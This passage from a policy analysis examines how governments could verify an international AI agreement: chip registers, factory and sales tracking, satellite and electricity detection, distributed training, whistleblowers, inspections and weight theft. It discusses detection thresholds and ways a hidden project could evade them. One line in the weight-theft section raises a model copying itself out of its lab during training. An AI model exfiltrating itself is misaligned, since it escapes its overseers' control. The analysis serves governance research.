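In the previous section's example, governments could tolerate a hidden cluster of up to about 79,000 chips if they needed a year to find and stop a secret project and the dangerous level was 10^27 FLOP. To enforce that limit in every country, they would need to know fairly exactly how many AI chips exist and who has them. Nobody knows this today, and giving one body the sole right to train would not change that.

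### How many chips are missing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work). The estimate is based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. It covers the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which Epoch AI says account for the large majority of the total. The count goes out of date quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025.

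Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a register could cover most of it with reports from these five American companies. The rest would be harder to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's ownership records, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a named owner. Of the remainder, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller firms or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

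If a public database doesn't list a chip's owner, the seller presumably still knows who bought it, and a government could demand the records. Smuggled chips are more worrying. MIRI's draft ban says that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These chips may be spread among many buyers, so even a million would not imply a secret cluster of that size.

The tolerable 79,000 chips are about 0.4% of the world's 20.2 million. A register that correctly listed 99% of the world's chips would still miss about 200,000, which would be too many if one government had collected them. If the stock tripled again, a 1% error would be about 600,000 chips. The UN Commission faced the same accounting problem with plutonium in 1946.

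### Following chips from the factory

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect violations, drawn from research on AI and on nuclear, biological and arms control, and from informal interviews with experts. They do not claim the list is complete, and they group the methods by the permission each needs. A government can use five of them by itself: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three need the consent of the suspected country, because inspectors have to enter its data centers, chip factories or AI companies. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, need the cooperation of chipmakers.

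New chips are easiest to count at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the output directly, or estimate its upper limit from the floor area and the number of machines that print circuits. MIRI's draft would have them track each chip and its fast memory through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a monitored data center. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

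The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the vehicles that came out. Chips are harder to recognise from outside than missiles, but the draft argues that inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits.

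Factory counts miss chips made in a plant that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A known plant in a state that refuses inspectors is a more immediate problem, and China already has a growing chip industry.

Sales records show where a chip went after it left the factory. Under MIRI's draft, authorities would collect several years of these records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to report them, and officials would compare those reports with the sales records. Wasil and colleagues add that customs officers could look for imports far beyond what a region's known data centers need, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The United States already does something similar for arms exports through its Blue Lantern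 programme, which checks buyers before a licence is granted and again after delivery.

Sales records are weakest for chips that have changed hands informally. They also depend on the honesty of the people who keep them, which is a serious limitation if the seller is a national company whose government is suspected of cheating.

Inspectors then have to confirm that registered chips are still where the owner says they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample, with cameras to discourage removals between visits. If an operator has declared 100,000 chips and removed 1,000 of them, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. But sampling from the register cannot find chips that were never registered.

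Location reporting could replace many of these visits. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to show which chip had answered. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. They expect secure new chips to take at least two years. Engineers could instead install a tamper-proof processor beside each existing chip. The processor might take one or two years to develop and another to produce and install. Engineers would need physical access to each chip, so someone would have to find the chips first.

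### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Searching for data centers might find chips that were never registered. Satellites are the obvious tool because they need no permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on company statements and building permits.

Epoch AI uses all three sources to map the world's large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates that the map covers about 45% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten report only 15%. Even at the top of Epoch's range, more than a fifth of the capacity is missing from the map.

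Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, and a government would have better tools for finding data centers. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. A 100-megawatt site can run roughly 70,000 to 100,000 H100s, so some of the sites that public researchers are most likely to miss are about as large as the biggest tolerable secret project.

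A data center's visibility to satellites depends mainly on its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what equipment a site of each size would normally have. MIRI's draft sets a registration deadline for owners of each size of cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Registration under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large site with its own electrical infrastructure and a strong heat signature | Day 1 |
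| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | Day 100 |

The best evidence for a cutoff near 10,000 chips is a small test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers found every one in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one test. Intelligence agencies may do better than Clymer's program.

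The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried seriously to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, although the upper end would be difficult. MIRI's draft is more optimistic about detection and says that intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Both estimates are about size, but the monopoly's safety depends on how long detection takes. The registration dates in the table do not show this, because they are targets for collecting reports, mostly on lawful clusters, and a state running a secret project would not report it.

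Electricity use is harder to disguise, but it is easier to mistake for that of another kind of facility. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. Counting the rest of the server, networking and cooling more fully, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, gives 14 megawatts. A utility would notice such a load, especially since data centers use nearly the same power day and night. But an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and most data centers are not used for AI. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which can use 500 megawatts.

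Inspectors can therefore use electricity records to decide where to look, but not to determine what is there. Getting the records usually requires the utility's cooperation, or espionage if the government refuses. According to MIRI's draft, the records are less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. The draft suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a data center.

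This signal is also getting weaker as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computation per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, work that takes 14 megawatts on today's chips would take about 5.5 megawatts on chips designed two years later. The world total already reflects this change. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the whole stock needs a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, half the allowance above.

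### Training spread over many sites

These methods become much less useful if a secret project can divide its training among many small sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models in more than one data center, connected by its own fast network. Other researchers have developed methods in which the sites exchange updates less often and so need less network capacity. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government would accept the penalty for dividing training. If twenty sites of 5,000 chips cost 30% more than one site of 100,000, a state willing to break a treaty would probably pay the difference.

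The evidence for this was still limited in late 2024. Much of the research had been small in scale, and Google's sites were openly connected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) nevertheless assumes that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency. This is one of four pessimistic assumptions, chosen so that the paper's conclusions will hold even if the technology develops badly for inspectors. The others are that better algorithms arrive quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. If distributed training works well, verification must cover small data centers too.

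A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the size that satellites found reliably in Clymer's test. But splitting a project across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of twenty such sites has an independent 5% chance of being found in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. They may then know about only 5,000 hidden chips, while the other nineteen sites can continue with 95% of the project's computing power. The chances of finding real sites would not be independent, because a good lead about one might expose the others, and a method that fails at one will probably fail at all of them.

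Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. First, dividing a project does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so factory counts and sales records remain as useful as before. Second, a search for data centers covers too much, since more than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, and some sites run classified government networks that no state would willingly open. Third, the chip supply chain is unusually easy to watch because it has so few factories.

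Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking which task would fail first as dangerous training required fewer chips. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would become more expensive but would still work, while finding hidden clusters would become intractable. Yet the eight proposals they compared focused more on known sites than on the supply of new chips or the search for hidden ones.

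Chip tracking has a large gap because it cannot recover chips that disappeared before it began. Scher and Thiergart say that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because from a distance they look like other computers. They therefore want both methods, with chip tracking as the main one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

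### People who know, and inspectors who follow up

Some of the most useful evidence about hidden chips would come from people. Baker and colleagues reviewed existing research, interviewed 18 experts, and described six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Equipment can monitor only the chips it is attached to, so the layers that rely on people matter most when a state has kept chips out of the system. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public records useful supplements, but less robust than the six layers.

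Programmes for whistleblowers and interviews could start soon because they need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. If 500 people know about a secret data center and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If careful selection cuts each person's chance to 0.02%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a state project, so any overall estimate of the chance of detection is largely a guess about how people would behave.

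Wasil and colleagues cite American financial regulation as evidence that rewards work. In 2016, three insiders revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards for the informants. The government protected those insiders from their employer, but an engineer at a secret military data center would have to report the government itself. MIRI's draft would offer such people asylum and safe travel for their families, and cites a 1992 law that gave American visas to up to 750 former Soviet scientists. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular in-person interviews, since a state may prevent its staff from contacting anyone.

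Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's permission, but their evidence is harder for third parties to verify, as Baker and colleagues note. Other governments may not believe an accusation if they cannot see the source, and an agency that reveals a source may lose it. Under MIRI's draft, members could pass information to a confidential office in the monitoring body, and the United States and China would each run their own verification effort with full access to the body's data. Harack and colleagues expect such unilateral methods to show the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its spending on chips and power plants, but not reliably what its computers are doing.

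On-site inspection can settle suspicions raised by other methods. MIRI's draft says that someone inside a large data center will recognise it at once from the racks and cooling equipment. A suspected state would have 24 hours to admit a team, and meanwhile officials from another member could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year, similar to the 18 that the New START nuclear treaty allowed.

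Twenty visits are far too few for a general search in a country with hundreds of large data centers, so inspectors would depend on good leads. The draft also requires every member of its executive council to consent to an inspection, and the council would begin with only the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection of itself unless the council excluded it from the vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

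### Where a sole developer makes a difference

Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because members of a joint institution normally see what it does with their contributions. They think agreements to regulate what data centers compute cannot be verified yet, but could be after five years of serious effort. A sole developer's members do both, pooling their resources to build AI and regulating everyone else's computers, and the pooling does not make the regulation easier to verify.

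*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check a research ban and groups those for covert projects separately from those for declared organisations and declared chips. This separation explains why a monopoly helps little with covert projects. When only one developer may legally train AI, inspectors can more easily judge what they find at known sites, but they must still locate a hidden cluster before they can judge it.

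| Link in the chain | With the sole right to train | With control of chip supply as well |
|---|---|---|
| Factory counts | No change | The body's own production records do much of the counting |
| Sales records and registers | No change | Simpler for new chips; old ones still need registering |
| Location reporting | No change | The body can order the feature in every new chip |
| Satellite images and electricity use | No change | A hidden site looks the same, but there should be fewer new ones |
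| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff can recognise illegal training more easily | Factory and delivery staff can also report diverted chips |
| Intelligence | No change | Fewer suppliers and buyers to watch |
| On-site inspection | No change in access | No change in access |

Having an exclusive developer helps whistleblowers by making the rule clearer, as a flat ban also would. Under a licensing system, an engineer who sees a large training run may not know whether the company has permission. That uncertainty hardly matters at a hidden cluster, because hiding the chips is already a violation.

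Controlling the chip supply helps more, because it reduces the number of chips that can go missing. A verifier with inspectors at the same factories could achieve most of this reduction without owning anything. Ownership would mainly remove the need to get records from companies that might falsify them. Member states would still want to check the body's own figures, since a shipment diverted to a favoured member would be as dangerous as a smuggled one.

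Owning every existing chip would not remove the need for a search either, because the body would need the same list as a verifier before it could buy or confiscate the chips. Governments could encourage owners to come forward by paying for their chips, as MIRI's draft proposes for clusters too small for satellites to notice, but a government planning a secret project would turn down the money.

Inspectors may have more chips to track under a sole developer than under a ban. MIRI's draft allows its council to limit yearly chip production, which slows the growth of the stock. A developer trying to keep its lead would want production to continue, and inspectors would have to track every additional chip. If founding a sole developer took a year longer than setting up a chip register, and supply controls did not start until the developer was founded, a stock growing at its 2025 rate would rise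 from about 20 million chips to about 60 million before anyone began to track them.

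## Companies, member states and states outside the agreement

How well any of these methods works depends partly on who is hiding the chips. Companies, member governments and non-members have different motives and different obligations to give access. Companies mostly want profit, while governments also fear what their rivals may be building.

### Companies

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments will accept outside monitoring of their companies more easily than monitoring of the state itself. A government may even welcome it, because other countries are more likely to believe its companies are obeying the rules if an outside inspector confirms it. National authorities would still do most of the daily work, since they write the laws, issue the licences, and can order cloud providers to check their customers. The international body would mostly check that the national authorities were doing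 this work properly.

*A Narrow Path* relies heavily on national regulators that would be largely independent of politicians and could stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. China's political system has little room for such a regulator. Its AI regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, which makes enforcement uneven. Local officials, who gain from growth and investment, may also protect a successful AI company in their region. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported industrial emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

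A treaty could ask China for competent regulators and outside checks, rather than for independent regulators. The IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites there alongside two Chinese agencies, neither of which is independent of the Party. An AI body could similarly send observers with central government inspectors. This would also help against local officials who wanted the company to cheat, but not if the central government wanted it to.

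The American weakness is that the government leaves much of the oversight to the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on a meeting on 3 December about the White House's voluntary AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. So each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the published milestones concerns the size of training runs. Officials therefore could not use the accord to confirm to an international body that no American company had exceeded a compute threshold.

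Washington is more willing to impose binding rules when the customer is Chinese. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of press reports, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A government that controls the supply of chips can influence who rents computing power in other countries. But the exemption means the restriction relies more on American cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

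A sole developer would make a weak regulator somewhat less dangerous, as would a flat ban. Under a licensing system, a regulator can help a favoured company by approving a risky run or accepting a misleading safety test. If no outside run above the threshold is legal, the regulator has none to approve, though it can still ignore illegal ones.

Companies also have a practical reason not to cheat. A secretly trained model would be hard to sell, because customers and competitors would notice a product far better than any lawful one. A company could use the model privately, for example to trade shares, but a government could use one for intelligence or weapons research for years without showing it to anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that designing a regime on the assumption that companies will remain the main actors would be dangerous, perhaps naive.

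### Member governments

A great power that joined would have to let foreigners check computers used by its armed forces and intelligence agencies. If military data centers were exempt, every member would have a lawful place to hide a training run. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this is harder to accept than an ordinary weapons inspection. Explosives work just as well after an inspector has counted them, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy because a rival that knows about them can defend against them. A sensor that showed only whether chips were training would reveal much less, but the armed forces would have to trust it.

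History offers little encouragement. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They examined three apparent exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union violated it in secret.
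- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons in space, where few people then thought them useful. It restricts deployment, not development.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. Once the technology began to look viable, the United States withdrew.

Great powers have nonetheless accepted some intrusive inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) let American and Russian inspectors make short-notice visits and keep a permanent presence at certain facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request an inspection of another member, which cannot refuse it. But START I left both sides with many nuclear weapons, and a state that has nuclear weapons can do without chemical ones. The great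 powers have not accepted inspections to enforce the loss of something they could not replace.

A sole developer might change this, because the models it offered members could be the missing substitute for their own. This is the best reason to think that joining would make a great power more willing to admit inspectors.

However, the offer is weakest in the case that matters most, a war between the United States and China. Both could use a joint model for logistics or to defend against terrorists, but neither could count on having it in a war with the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states might trust an international monopoly because it could not use the technology for political advantage. But an organisation that stayed out of its members' conflicts would be a poor supplier to their armies. Each government would therefore still have a military reason to run a secret project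 and to suspect the other of running one.

A monopoly also requires more from the leading power than a simple cap does. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to agree before any country has a large lead, because afterwards it is hard to offer the leading country anything valuable enough. Leading countries may also overestimate how long their advantage will last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" develop its own bomb, although Oppenheimer had given him good reasons to expect it would.

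Even a great power that admits inspectors may later expel them for unrelated reasons. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits. Losing an important way of checking was tolerable for a time because both still had large arsenals. With AI, a member that hosted enough chips could expel inspectors and carry out a forbidden training run in under a month.

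States usually enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate in kind, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving a transformative technology might give the violator enough power to make retaliation impossible. MIRI's draft agreement would require a departing member to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. That clause would be more useful against a state that left reluctantly than against one that left to build advanced AI itself.

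### States outside the agreement

Members can refuse to sell chips to a non-member, watch it from a distance, and attach conditions to trade, all without its consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside them. Suppliers can act without the buyer's participation, as they do under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries.

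Such controls tend to erode because companies want to sell and governments make exceptions for friendly countries. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Western countries' strict committee on exports to communist states. The arrangement includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. Chip designs change every year or two, so a coalition that needed every member's agreement to update its list could soon be controlling the wrong chips.

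MIRI nevertheless argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption. MIRI is defending its proposed ban, but a sole developer would face the same objection, that countries outside the agreement could continue developing AI and overtake the members. MIRI answers that the members would control the chips. They would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members would also monitor their own data centers so that outsiders could not rent computing power there.

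Under the plan, members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Because so few people have the necessary skills, even a handful who moved could greatly help a foreign project. Members would ban imports of AI services developed outside the agreement, so that less careful foreign companies could not undercut members' own companies.

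MIRI accepts that this would not eliminate the danger, since one successful outside project could undo everyone else's restraint. It also acknowledges that outsiders could keep improving chips and algorithms, but thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage.

The argument is convincing for most countries. A state with a few thousand chips and no advanced factories could not do much without outside help. A state with a large stock of imported chips could do more, but MIRI expects most such states to join because they rely on trade with, and technology from, the United States, China or both.

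MIRI assumes that China joins at the start. It says that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips. But Forethought's and Belfield's plans would probably start without China, leaving the most capable rival outside.

China already has too many chips for an export ban to be enough. Epoch AI attributes roughly 1.1 million chips to China without naming an owner. If one project could use all of them, it would have about fourteen times the 79,000 that was tolerable in the earlier example. If a fifth of them failed every year, which is an assumption, the number would take about twelve years to fall below 79,000, and improvements in algorithms would have lowered the tolerable number long before then.

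China is also making its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. The H200 is the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind". He had an interest in defending American policy, but MIRI also describes China's progress as slow.

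Being behind matters less for reaching a fixed danger level than for winning a race. If Chinese chips were a third as fast as the H100, 300,000 of them would match 100,000 H100s and reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. They would need more buildings and probably more electricity, which would make them easier to detect. But a non-member could train openly without breaking the agreement, and members might know all about the project and still be unable to stop it without risking a war. Better detection does not solve that problem, so a sole developer that excluded China would need either a lead it could defend or a separate agreement with China.

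### A share of the benefits and of control

A sole developer can offer governments the benefits of the most advanced AI and a say in how it is built. Verifiers can offer some benefits too, but not a share in new frontier systems, because they don't build any. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully and that the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. MIRI's proposal would give members access to shared computing power for approved uses.

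These benefits give a state a strong reason to join but much less reason to obey afterwards, because a member that cheats in secret keeps receiving them until someone catches it. Suppose membership is worth B to a government, a secret AI system would be worth an additional V, and the chance of discovery is d. If the government loses both when it is discovered, and there is no other punishment, it gains by cheating when (1 − d)(B + V) > B, or V > B × d/(1 − d). With a 10% chance of discovery, the secret system only has to be worth more than a ninth as much as membership. With a 50% chance, it must be worth more than membership, and with a 90% chance, more than nine times as much. Sharing benefits therefore makes detection a more effective deterrent but cannot replace it.

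An offer to share benefits is most persuasive to governments that mainly want economic growth, public services or protection from others' AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research by Stafford and Trager (2022) showing that formal guarantees to share benefits can persuade some less powerful states to drop out of a race for transformative AI. Inspectors would then have fewer countries to worry about. But a system shared with rivals will not satisfy a government that wants an advantage over them.

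The same limit applies to states that care little about trade. MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea suffered crippling sanctions, but it also acquired nuclear weapons. Sanctions over a secret AI project might similarly punish the government without stopping the project.

Iran's experience shows that promised benefits also depend on whether the countries promising them keep their word. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, but complied less and less as the sanctions tightened. A country that closed its AI laboratories in exchange for access to a joint system would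 worry that its partners might cut it off, and it could not quickly rebuild what it had given up.

A vote in the organisation might reassure a state about joining. The IAEA offers one model for balancing powerful states against the rest. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of its board's 35 seats, and members elect the other 22. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving major powers digital keys, so that a training run could not start unless all of them agreed. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. This could make joining safer for both, but it would not make their military data centres any more open.

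Poorer countries may also have other sources of AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If a sole developer excluded China, many governments could get useful AI without joining, so the threat to withhold the developer's benefits would be much weaker. If China were a founder, these governments would have fewer alternatives but also more reason to fear that two great powers were running the organisation for their own benefit.

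### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit AI development or to inspect each other. South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing. They established the dialogue in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, and agreed to create a channel for notifying each other about AI incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place by November, according to the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

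In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that reduced the risk of misunderstanding. An incident channel could help in an emergency, but each government would decide what to report.

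Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. This promise is new, though the two countries agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments are therefore a long way from letting inspectors into military data centers.

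Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. China's government opposed the American rule of 16 November, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out both an international inspectorate and a sole developer while he holds that view. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

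## The extra work of building, and what it gives back to detection

The IAEA's regular budget, which covers its inspections and other programmes, is roughly 400 million euros a year. A sole developer would spend far more than that on development alone. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost between 10 and 100 million dollars, and the cluster used for it about ten times as much. If the trend continued, a run around 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Forethought proposes funding runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to put its project decisively ahead.

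Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. The programme was notoriously late and over budget. A sole AI developer that fell as far behind schedule could lose the lead that makes a monopoly worthwhile.

A sole developer would also have to keep its own systems safe. A verifier can ask a company for evidence that a model is safe and refuse a licence if the evidence is poor, but a sole developer has to both produce the evidence and judge it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out what this would require of a project run by the US government, and most of it would apply to an international one. She argues that a model can be dangerous before release, because its developers might misuse it or it might copy itself out of the laboratory during training. She wants technical teams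 to report at fixed intervals, whenever a model shows an ability from an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. The choice of factor affects how often models are tested. OpenAI's rules call for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase, so tenfold growth would trigger three rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and only one under the others. Under her proposal, staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse the next run.

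### Stolen weights

Protecting the models affects detection more than any other duty. Nearly all the methods for finding a secret project rely on the enormous scale of training, and a thief who has the finished weights doesn't need to train a model.

If the sole developer's best model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold and run the whole model. MIRI's draft ban would let anyone keep that many chips without monitoring.

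The thief might want to train the model further, for example to stop it refusing to help with weapons. If that took 1% of the 10^27 FLOP used in the original training, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 29 days, compared with almost eight years for the full training run. The limit of about 79,000 hidden chips in the earlier example applied to a project that trained from scratch. No similar limit protects anyone after a theft, so inspectors would have to notice the theft or the use of the stolen model.

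Belfield describes a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. A company needs the fourth or fifth level to withstand a determined state, and in 2024 no company met the third. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's conclusion that it may be impossible to stop a determined state without government help. A project founded by governments would have that help, but Belfield expects the security measures, including intrusive vetting, approval for foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, to slow research and put off recruits.

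An international project also has more nationalities to vet. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield's plan would keep adversaries out of the project because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. The founders would therefore have to choose between leaving China outside with its own chips and admitting Chinese staff to the laboratory.

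Members would need proof that no copy of the weights had left. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this might be possible if the weights stayed in one data center, but other countries would have to be able to verify the security measures, which would also have to work against insiders.

Theft is also a risk without a monopoly. Under a licensing system, several companies hold frontier weights and a thief can pick the least careful one, so Forethought lists easier protection of the weights as an advantage of a monopoly. Under a flat ban, a thief can steal only existing models. A sole developer has one set of weights to guard, but they become more valuable every year.

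### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can get some of the same benefit without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it with their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports Anthropic's later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million more in about six weeks. It also cautions that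 nobody has independently verified these counts.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extends the accusation to six companies. It describes copying as the core of their strategy and a way to greatly shorten development and cut its cost. The details are less convincing than the general claim. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

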